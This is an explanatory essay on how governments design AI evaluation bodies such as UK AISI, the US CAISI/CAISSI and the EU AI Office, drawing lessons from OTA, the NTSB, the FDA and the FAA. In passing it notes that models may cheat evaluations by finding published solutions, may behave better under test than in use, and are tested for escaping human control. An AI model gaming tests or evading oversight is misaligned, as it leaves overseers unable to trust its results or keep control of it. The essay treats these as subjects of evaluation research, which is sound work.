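# How governments design AI evaluation bodies: expertise, transparency, advice and power over release

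## What a government AI evaluation body does

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models itself, whether or not it has power to regulate them. The models are mostly large general-purpose systems like those behind ChatGPT. The body tests more for danger than for quality. It checks whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, how easily a user can get round its safeguards, and whether it might escape the control of the people running it. Britain set up the first such body in November 2023, the United States followed, and the European Union gave similar work to an office that also enforces its AI law.

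The British and American bodies have both changed their names. The British body began as the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary announced that it would become the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI (Kyle, 2025). The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025).

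On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order is number 14434, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page that the agency has since updated. By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name CNA used that day in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Recent American documents therefore use "SI" to mean what "AI" meant before.

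### One model through a test

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines an evaluation as a thorough assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. These include abilities that help criminals and other attackers, effects on society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of the system's safeguards, and tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control.

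For example, suppose a company plans to release a new model in a few weeks, and officials want to know whether it would help an amateur break into a firm's network. The model and its scores are invented, but the steps are typical.

Testers first need access to the model, which they can get before the public does under a testing agreement, a voluntary contract with the developer. A test at that point is called a pre-deployment evaluation. Access can be black-box, meaning testers send the model text and read its replies, much as a paying customer would, or white-box, meaning they can also inspect its internal workings. The OECD.AI essay *AI Safety Institutes* (2024) also distinguishes between a model before and after tuning, the later stage of training in which developers, among other things, teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The distinction matters because if a tuned model refuses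 to write attack code, testers learn that the refusals work but very little about whether the model is able to write it.

An evaluation body can test an open-weight model without an agreement with the developer, because anyone can download the model's files. NIST reported that CAISI evaluated one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. But testers who rely on the download can start only after release, when nobody can recall the files.

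Evaluators next try to draw out the model's full ability with tools, prompts and enough computing time, which is called elicitation. A model asked once, in a chat window, to break into a network will probably produce a generic essay on network security. The same model may get in if it has a command line, somewhere to keep notes, the right instructions and several hours of repeated attempts. Evaluators may therefore underestimate what a system can do, a danger that ministers were already calling the "evaluation-capability gap" in 2023. Although a successful break-in proves that the model has the ability, a failure shows only that these testers could not find it with the time and skill they had.

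Then the testers score the attempts. Suppose they have built fifty practice networks, each hiding a string of characters that a program can check. If the model finds thirty of the strings, it scores 60 per cent. NIST guidance, as summarised by the government contracting news site ExecutiveGov, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is an estimate of performance across the broader population of similar questions. The officials care about generalized accuracy because real attackers won't encounter those fifty networks. If the fifty were a random sample of similar networks, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the 95 per cent range would run from roughly 46 to 74 per cent. Test-builders rarely choose their tasks at random, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

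The same guidance points evaluators towards generalized linear mixed models. A very simple one says, for a model that solves a given task with probability *p*:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = ability of the model − difficulty of the task

and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. An evaluator who fits this to the results of several models can begin to tell a weak model from a hard set of tasks, which a plain average cannot do. The estimate of uncertainty also becomes more precise, provided that the evaluator has specified the model correctly. Many evaluators still use simpler methods.

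A score can also be wrong for a simpler reason. A model with internet access might find the hidden string in a published solution, and the checking program would count that as a break-in. The centre's research blog, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, has a post on this called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations".

Even if the 60 per cent score is accurate, it does not answer the officials' question, which was about amateurs, who already have search engines. The score needs a baseline for comparison, such as an earlier model, a human expert, or people working without the model. Uplift is the difference the model makes compared with people working without it. Suppose the testers recruit eighty novices and give half of them a search engine and the other half a search engine plus the model. Eight of the first forty get into a practice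 network, as do fourteen of the second forty. The uplift is 15 percentage points, which looks alarming. But with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +34 points, so the trial cannot rule out that the model made no difference. A bigger trial would narrow the interval, but there may not be time for one if the release is a few weeks away. The methods are also unsettled. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI opened a first draft of guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to public comment, with a deadline of 22 February.

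Last, the testers report their findings. The developer may want them in time to fix something, a security agency may want the details of the attack, and a minister may want one page. The British plan was to share results with all of them, and with foreign partners and the public, where appropriate. The report will not contain a certificate, since the founding paper ruled out designating any system as "safe". That was the only defensible position, because a failed attack proves so little.

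### Why a government would test for itself

Developers run tests like this on their own models. The most obvious reason for a government to repeat them is that developers have a conflict of interest, since a company that discovers a dangerous ability a week before launch bears the cost of the delay. In 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and the UK government complained that no one outside those companies could verify the results.

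The founding paper for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called for tests "independent of commercial pressures", but it is unclear how independent a government body can be. AISI depends on companies for early access to their models, and it recruits from them. It lists a research director who came from Google DeepMind and a vice-chair who once led the governance team at OpenAI. Their skills would be hard to find elsewhere, and the staff need not be biased. Still, the paper was the government's case for its own new institute, and one should read its claims about independence with that in mind.

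Secret knowledge is a stronger reason for governments to test models themselves. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps defeat real weapon-makers, and states keep that secret. Ministers argued that only governments can run such evaluations. A government could give a private laboratory the necessary clearance, but it would still choose whom to clear. The argument is also weaker for some evaluation bodies than for others. The American centre's mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations and to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. So secrecy may be a good reason for some part of the state to test models, but not for this centre to do it.

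A government body can also rank different companies' models by giving them all the same test. Developers' own results may not be comparable, because each developer chooses its own tasks, elicitation and baseline. The body can also hold information that competition law and trade secrets prevent rivals from sharing with one another. The British paper proposed the institute as a "trusted intermediary" for that purpose.

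A private tester with enough money and access could provide the common standard, and perhaps the independence too. But it would not answer to voters or improve the government's understanding of AI. Ministers gave the need for that understanding as a separate reason for a government body, arguing that officials who do not understand AI will write bad rules for it.

### Setting standards, testing, advising, deciding

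Government evaluation of AI involves four roles: setting standards, testing, advising and deciding. Standard-setters specify how to run a test, such as the break-in test, so that two laboratories would get the same answer. Testers run it. Advisers explain to a minister or the developer what a result means, such as a 15-point uplift with a wide margin of error. Decision-makers determine whether the model can be released. A government doesn't have to give all four roles to one organisation.

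For cars, the US government gives most of these jobs to one agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It crashes cars into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national safety standards. The Associated Press drew this comparison in a report that América TeVé ran in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

UK AISI tests AI systems and advises both ministers and companies. Its founders wrote that it "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions, which leaves those decisions to developers. The institute says its access allows it, among other things, to support developers' "safety-related decisions".

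CAISI also tests AI systems, and it is more involved in standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to develop guidelines with the rest of NIST and to help industry write voluntary standards. It also advises government buyers. An agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, brings its evaluations into AI procurement, where a company could lose a customer over a poor result without any effect on the release. CAISI's mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which fits none of the four roles. Defending the industry abroad gives CAISI at least some reason to prefer favorable test results, although its mandate also includes looking for vulnerabilities in American systems.

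The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is primarily a regulator, though it also tests models. A body that can punish companies can also compel them to disclose information, and it can act on its findings without relying on anyone else. But a developer facing possible prosecution has a strong incentive to hand over only what the law requires. Testers that rely on voluntary cooperation may hear things earlier and more frankly, as long as the developer finds the relationship worthwhile.

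### The main bodies

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Access to models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministers' decision, in a policy paper of 2023 | By agreement | None |
| CAISI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Commerce secretary's decision of 2025 | By agreement | None in its mandate |
| AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act | By law | Sanctions to enforce the Act |

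A minister can usually reshape a body that another minister set up, and the name changes show how easily this can happen. Draft text of June 2026 from the House Science Committee (2026) would instead establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by statute. The last column also leaves out some of what affects an American release. Executive Order 14409, which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) dates to 2 June 2026, created a way for chosen organisations to receive early access to models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

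Japan, Canada and Singapore had their own evaluation bodies by mid-2024. The OECD's entry on the British institute, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), also lists South Korea and France among the countries that followed its model. Their mandates are similar but not identical. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their work in a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

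### Four design questions

Whatever its legal form, an evaluation body needs staff, tools and tests that match the models companies are building now, and these go out of date quickly. Public institutes compete for engineers with some of the richest companies in the world, and not every country can afford to try. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* judged American capacity insufficient and proposed a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing. Out-of-date skills do the most harm in elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, because testers who miss an ability have no way of knowing that they missed it.

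The body has to decide how much to publish. A full account of the break-in test might reveal a company's trade secrets or show others how to carry out the attack. But if the body publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the test was careful, and the complaint that ministers made about the companies in 2023 applies to the government as well.

To be useful, a finding must also reach someone who can act on it, in time and in terms they understand. The recipient might be the developer's safety team, a minister, a bank whose software has the flaw, or an allied government. An institute inside a ministry has different close contacts from a centre inside a measurement laboratory. Which routes for sharing findings work, and who do they leave out?

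The strongest power a government body can have over release is preclearance, a rule that a product may not go on sale until the body approves it. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has that power, but their tests can still affect when a model is released. A developer might hold a model back for a week to fix what the testers found, or might cite a result that raised no concerns as a reason to go ahead.

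## Earlier agencies that tested, advised or licensed, before 2023

American agencies were advising on new technology, investigating its failures and licensing its products long before any government tested an AI model. Four of them are relevant to the design of an evaluation body. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress until Congress ended its funding. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can only recommend changes. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug may go on sale. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking.

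### Advice without a protected budget

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members depended on the executive branch for technical advice, often about projects that the executive branch wanted them to fund. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

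OTA's founders designed it so that neither party would control it. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The director had a seat but no vote. Staff could begin a study only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board. A committee's senior minority member could request one through the committee chair.

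OTA gave each report to the committee that requested it. It could also publish the report, unless that would break national security law or the board decided to withhold it under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. An AI evaluation body could copy this rule almost word for word. The rule is more definite than the British plan to share results where appropriate, and it leaves the decision to withhold with politicians from both parties. But the exemptions cover trade secrets, so a cautious board could still withhold a lot.

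Over two decades OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, which set out options without recommending one. Some took 18 months or more, and members of Congress complained that reports arrived after they had already decided. Others thought the office was biased, especially after it criticised President Reagan's planned missile shield in the 1980s. But in 1995, when a new Republican majority was looking for cuts, critics mainly argued that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the budget, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other offices could do the same work. A colleague proposed moving most of the staff to the Congressional Research Service with about a third less money, but the proposal failed. Congress then appropriated just enough money to close the office.

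Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the office still legally exists, but it has no board, staff or money. In 2019 the House voted to spend $6 million to revive it, but the final spending act left the money out.

An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, attributes OTA's closure partly to its neutrality, because an office that took no positions had trouble showing what it did that a research library could not. I think OTA's dependence on annual funding mattered at least as much, since critics could close it by leaving out a line of spending, which is easier than repealing a statute.

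The same weakness could affect the American AI testing centre. In March 2025 Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urged Congress to authorise the centre permanently in law and to fund it adequately. A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre by announcement, but OTA's statute did not stop Congress from defunding it. Multi-year funding would protect the centre better, although a determined Congress could cancel that too.

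OTA is a poor guide to how to test products, because the law forbade it to run laboratories or test facilities. It studied whole technologies, so it rarely needed a company to hand over an unreleased product. It also relied heavily on outside contractors for expertise. An AI evaluation body will find that harder, because many of the people who best understand the newest models work for the few companies that build them. An 18-month study would also probably describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

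### Recommendations without the power to compel

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 as an independent agency inside the Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress moved it out of the department, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of government. The department regulates transport, so investigators may have to blame it for a crash.

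*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) travel to the accident site, read the flight logs and maintenance records, and interview staff. The board then publishes the probable cause and recommends changes to whoever can make them, such as a manufacturer, an airline or a regulator. It cannot order anyone to act, and any new aviation rule has to be written by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

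Recipients have nevertheless carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations the NTSB has closed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That is impressive for an agency that cannot compel anyone to act, but the figure leaves out open recommendations, which usually take several years to close, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page.

Some recipients have also been much more reluctant to act than the average suggests. The magazine article *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reported one journalism centre's count that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations. That count may include open recommendations, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 82 per cent. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found hundreds of recommendations stuck for years while agencies argued about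 whether the safety benefit was worth the cost.

In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route that March, and by its account the transport secretary acted on them immediately. Its final report, in early 2026, made 50 more recommendations. Six months later, the board's chairwoman was publicly pressing for action on those still open (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

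Publicity probably accounts for much of the NTSB's influence. Each year the NTSB gives Congress a list of the recommendations that the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard failed to carry out acceptably. An AI evaluation body could publish a similar list of what it told developers to fix and whether they did. It would need the right to publish, which a developer might resist granting when negotiating a testing agreement.

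*AI threats to national security* proposes an investigator that could also give orders: after an incident, the agency could both demand information from AI companies and require them to change their security measures. That would avoid the fate of the railway recommendations, but an agency that gives orders has a stake in those orders having been right. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that aviation keeps incident reports honest by separating operators, regulators and investigators, and warns that without this separation operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. I find the case for separation stronger, provided that some other body has the power to act. The EU's AI Office both tests and enforces, so it would have to investigate its own mistakes.

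The comparison is weaker on evidence. An aeroplane crash is obvious, and investigators can recover the flight recorders. Harm from an AI model may be hard to notice or to trace to the model, and the developer owns the logs and may have changed the model by the time anyone investigates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent. An evaluation body also does much of its work before any harm has occurred, so its warnings are predictions, which a company can dispute more easily than physical evidence from a crash.

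### Approval before sale, and who pays for it

People who want AI to need government approval before release usually have drug approval in mind. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and AI critic, asked Congress for an "FDA-like" regime in 2023. By July 2026, the Cato Institute was objecting that the White House might have created one in practice.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A drug company, for example, tests a molecule on animals and then on people, first for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers and later for safety and effectiveness in patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees the results at roughly the same time as the company. The company then submits a huge dossier, and the agency decides whether to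 approve the drug.

The FDA's veto affects what companies do well before the agency decides on a drug. They run tests they would otherwise skip, because the FDA's standard of evidence is likely to be higher than their own. They also have reason to stay on good terms with the agency, since their profits depend on drugs it has not yet approved. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with technology regulation, where rich firms can treat fines as a routine expense.

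Requiring approval before sale delays new drugs. Approval of a new drug application took an average of 31.3 months between 1985 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. The 1992 act let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for hiring reviewers, and the agency adopted target deadlines for its decisions. The average from 1993 to 1996 was 20.8 months, about a third less.

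The average review time for standard drugs continued to fall, from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. For priority drugs, which promise a large advance on existing treatments, it fell from 20 months to six. These figures come from Congress's audit office, the GAO, as reported in HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* (2002). Other counts differ, partly because they cover different drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports a fall from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

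Reviews got much faster, and GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) credited the fees, which paid for more reviewers. The extra staff and the deadlines arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. But the deadlines clearly matter, since GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020) found that initial review times largely reflected the targets set under the fee law.

The evidence on safety is more disputed. The GAO found that the share of newly approved drugs later withdrawn had risen since the act, but that the size of the rise depended on the period chosen. According to BioCentury's *GAO reports on PDUFA* (2002), the FDA replied that the increase appeared only in one four-year period and rested on very few withdrawals. The reply had some merit, because the rate before the act was about 2 per cent, so one extra withdrawal per hundred drugs would raise it by half.

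*GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (Lurie, 2002) cited a 1998 survey by the campaign group Public Citizen, in which FDA reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved over three years. The survey shows that managers sometimes overruled reviewers. It can't show that they did so more often after the fees came in, because it had no earlier period to compare.

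A more informative study looked at the deadlines themselves. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter (who later wrote about AI), Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs by when the FDA approved them. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely to be withdrawn later or to need serious safety warnings as those approved earlier or after the deadline. The drugs that missed the deadline did not do worst, which counts against the explanation that difficult drugs simply take longer to review. The study was observational and serious safety problems are rare, so the exact multiple is uncertain. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the analysis and was preparing a rebuttal.

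Psychiatric Times quoted Carpenter and his colleagues as recommending "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". I think this is the most useful lesson for AI. Pre-deployment testers nearly always work against a launch date set by the developer, so they are constantly in the position of an FDA reviewer in the last two months before a deadline. More staff would help, and so would the right to report that testing is unfinished.

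The fees that drug companies pay the FDA raise a question about independence, as do AI companies' payments to their auditors. But drug companies have less leverage, because they can't take their applications to a more lenient agency for US approval the way an AI company can choose a different auditor next time.

Drug approval also depends on conditions that AI does not yet meet. Carpenter and Ezell first note that a molecule stays the same after approval, while developers and users can change what a model can do by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. Regulators would have to decide which of these changes need a new approval. Even for drugs, follow-up after approval has fallen short. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Refusing to approve a model also might not prevent harm, because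 someone could steal the unreleased model and use it, whereas a rejected drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf.

Testing is the larger difficulty. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and can estimate how often a drug causes it, but AI testers have no comparable list of harms, let alone reliable probabilities for them. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008. Those tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices because nobody had imagined one. Unlike a molecule, a model might also behave better during a test than in use.

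Other features of AI make approval easier. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators could probably detect it, and a market with a few large developers is easier to supervise than one with thousands. Carpenter and Ezell say they are not claiming that approval is impossible.

### Testing by the manufacturer's own staff

In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but Boeing's employees had done most of the checking. By then the company was certifying 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). That figure shows how much the FAA had delegated, but it says little about risk, because some parts matter far more to safety than others.

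The FAA had long delegated checks to Boeing employees, and the change that seems to have mattered most was in whom they reported to. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) explains that before 2004 the FAA appointed individual engineers inside the company. Boeing paid them, but they reported directly to the agency. A later programme, Organization Designation Authorization, delegated the oversight to the company as a whole. Press reports after the crashes said that managers had discouraged some Boeing employees from reporting problems they had noticed with the aircraft's software.

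In 2012 the Office of Inspector General substantiated complaints from FAA staff that their managers were ignoring or overriding attempts to hold Boeing to account. For example, managers had overturned a staff recommendation to remove one of the administrators of Boeing's delegated programme.

The 2012 findings suggest that the regulator of the 737 MAX still had at least some of its experts and that managers overruled them, though people often describe the case as one of lost expertise. But engineers who spend their careers reviewing a manufacturer's paperwork get less practice at finding faults themselves, so I expect delegation to erode their skills eventually. Hiring good testers won't protect an evaluation body from either problem if its leaders can ignore them or if it stops running its own tests.

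Congress responded in 2020 with a law that limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. Problems with the FAA's oversight of Boeing continued. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight because four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. The NTSB blamed Boeing's failures in training and supervision, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and auditing as a contributing cause. The fault arose in manufacturing rather than certification, so the 2020 law was not aimed directly at it. The finding also shows the value of the 1974 separation, because the FAA would have been unlikely to reach it about its own work.

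As in this case, AI developers know far more about their products than the government does. But the FAA had legal authority over certification and delegated part of the work, whereas the British and American evaluation bodies have no such authority. The pre-2004 arrangement, in which testers worked inside the company but reported to someone outside it, may still be a useful model for AI.

Aircraft certification also relies on engineers understanding the product in a way that AI developers do not understand theirs. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) cites the standard for critical aerospace systems as at most one failure in a billion hours of use. Nobody could demonstrate that by testing alone. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, the 95 per cent upper limit on its hourly failure rate is about 3/*n*, so the test would need three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years on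 a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the design, using parts whose behaviour they understand. According to the same paper, it can be difficult even to interpret an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. AI evaluators therefore rely mostly on tests of behaviour, and a few hundred of those cannot rule out rare failures.

### Learning before certifying

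One reply to much of this is that people in the older industries once knew little too. A Semafor column about the White House's plans for testing AI compared today's models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, when flying was "a good way to die". Air travel became safe over decades, as regulators and engineers learned from accidents. In 1926 Congress made the Department of Commerce, which now houses the American AI testing centre, responsible for investigating crashes.

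Drug regulation also developed slowly. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the 1906 drug law let the federal government remove products from sale but not block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug worked became compulsory only in 1962. The regulator demanded more as statistics and clinical trials improved. On this view, immature tests are a reason to start with reporting requirements and voluntary testing, and to add a veto if the science comes to justify it. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation for frontier AI, but it also lists measures that governments should pursue first.

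I find this persuasive for risks that resemble plane crashes, where each accident is terrible but limited and people can learn from it. It is much less persuasive for the worst risks that evaluation bodies look for, such as help with a biological weapon. The Semafor column concedes that anyone who takes seriously the prospect of humanity losing control of AI would have to regard it as the first technology too dangerous to learn about in this way. Carpenter and Ezell raise the same problem with their own gradual approach, since the most severe harms may be hard to recover from. Aviation and medical regulators did not have to solve this problem, and Carpenter and Ezell do not offer a solution.

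## Hiring experts and gaining access to models, 2023–2024

In June 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to chair a new Taskforce that was supposed to test frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, for dangers. Britain was due to host an international summit on the subject in under five months. The department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher who had worked on frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to join.

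### A start-up inside a ministry

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary had announced the Taskforce in April. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the Taskforce was modelled on the unit that had handled Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each of them to agree that British officials could test their models before release.

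In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government". Legally it was an ordinary part of DSIT. The department's most senior civil servant accounted for the Taskforce's spending, the usual Treasury controls applied, and ministers answered for it in Parliament. Unusually, Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office, and its advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

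Direct access to Sunak probably helped most with the companies, since their chief executives had made their commitments to him personally. It also tied the project to one politician, who lost a general election in the summer of 2024. The institute survived the change of government, and Hogarth remained its chair. Its founding paper had promised to keep annual funding at its 2024/25 level until the end of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. The Office of Technology Assessment never had a promise that long, although a later government could break this one without repealing a law.

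In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The research team moved to the Institute, and DSIT kept the Taskforce's other job of finding uses for AI in public services.

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June 2023 to more than 50 in early September. By 30 October it was 150, according to the second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). In February 2024, Hogarth reported in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the total was 168 years and that he had 23 technical researchers. He said he wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and there were more than 30 by May.

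Years of experience are a poor measure of whether a team's skills match the newest models. The total falls only when somebody leaves, and a year spent on the models of 2018 counts as much as a year spent on the latest ones. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) contained better evidence. Staff had built AI agents (models equipped with tools to carry out a series of actions) that ranked in the top three on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants. Building agents takes much the same skill as elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. However, this was a single ranking on one date, and the institute was reporting its own result.

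The researchers also needed their own access to powerful computers. Tests that involve questioning a company's model usually run on the company's machines, but studying a model's internal workings or retraining an open-weight model takes a lot of computing power. The Taskforce began by working with Downing Street's data science team. It then helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in a national programme to which the AI Security Institute has priority access. The institute now values the computing in that programme and a related one at more than £1.5 billion, but it shares the machines with other researchers.

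### Exceptions to the pay and hiring rules

Hogarth wrote in October 2023 that persuading leading researchers to join the government had been the hardest part of the job. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he added. The institute still had to pay far more than the civil service normally does. Its first adverts offered between £85,000 and £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*.

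DSIT reached these figures by adding an allowance to each base salary. In one advert on Jobs Go Public, the top grade had a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £56,230 to £66,230, for a total of £125,000 to £135,000. Employees can spend the allowance as they like, but it does not count towards their pensions. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of the base salary, or about £20,000 a year at that grade, compared with about £39,000 if the full £135,000 counted.

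Because of the split, an advert for the institute's director offered £100,000, less than many of the researchers working under that director could earn. Another advert, for someone to manage the institute's pay and reward, listed "improved clarity and momentum on senior pay and technical allowance issues" as a sign of success. Neither advert is dated, but the second suggests that the problem continued after the founding period.

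Hiring quickly was the other difficulty. British civil servants are normally hired through fair and open competition, but leading AI researchers expect to go from application to first day in about a week. The law lets a regulator, the Civil Service Commission, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it responded when the institute asked for help in 2024. It approved a type of role, with conditions such as technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute could then hire a small number of people on those terms. The Commission monitored how the institute used these "Class Approvals", expanded them, and later offered them to other organisations.

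This is the regulator's account of its own scheme, and it omits how many people the institute hired this way and how long the process took. The Commission counts transparency among the safeguards because it publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, but those are senior posts and most testers are well below them. In its *Response* to a freedom of information request, the government listed such appointments from the summer of 2024 but withheld the name of a technical employee of the institute as personal data. Withholding a junior official's name is normal, but it means that an outsider cannot check whether the person testing a company's model used to work there.

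### The American institute and the figures to 2026

The United States founded its institute at the same time as the British one, but inside NIST. The head of such a unit answers to NIST, which answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. TIME described NIST's offices in Maryland and Colorado as mouldy. Congress funds NIST annually, and federal pay scales generally stop just below $200,000.

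NIST was used to writing standards with industry, and in February 2024 the Commerce Department launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups, including the leading AI developers, to help develop guidelines and test methods. This was a cheap way to gather expertise, and it suits standards because the people who will use a standard ought to have a say in it. It helps less with testing, since NIST could hardly assign one developer's employee to look for dangers in a rival's unreleased model.

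| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK technical researchers | 1 (June) | 23 (February); more than 30 (May) | More than 100 |
| Their combined frontier experience | 3 years (June); 150 (October) | 168 years (January) | – |
| Highest UK pay, apart from senior leaders | £135,000 | – | £145,000 |
| UK funding | £100m to start | Pledged yearly to the end of the decade | £66m a year |
| US funding | – | – | $10m a year |

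The American figure comes from an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which put it at about one-eighth of the British budget. In January 2025, TIME had called the British budget ten times as large as the American one. The gap may not have narrowed since then, because TIME used the initial £100 million, a starting investment rather than a yearly budget. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a British total of £360 million, which would last about five and a half years at £66 million a year.

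Ten million dollars would pay for 40 employees for a year if each cost $250,000, including benefits and overheads, but would leave nothing for computing or contractors. The American centre can call on colleagues elsewhere in NIST and in other agencies, so comparing budgets exaggerates the difference in what the two bodies can do, though probably not by a factor of eight. Their highest salaries are much closer than their budgets, since £145,000 is about $195,000.

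Both governments pay far less than the AI companies. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that many of the British institute's staff had turned down packages worth several million dollars. A package of $2 million a year is about ten times the institute's highest ordinary salary, which rose by about 7 per cent between 2023 and 2026. Five such packages would use up the American institute's whole budget.

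### Keeping people current

Even an expert hired in 2023 who knew that year's models perfectly would be out of date by 2026. The simplest remedy is to replace staff often. An early job advert for the British institute, posted on Jobijoba, offered posts of 12 to 24 months, and some staff call their time there a "tour of duty".

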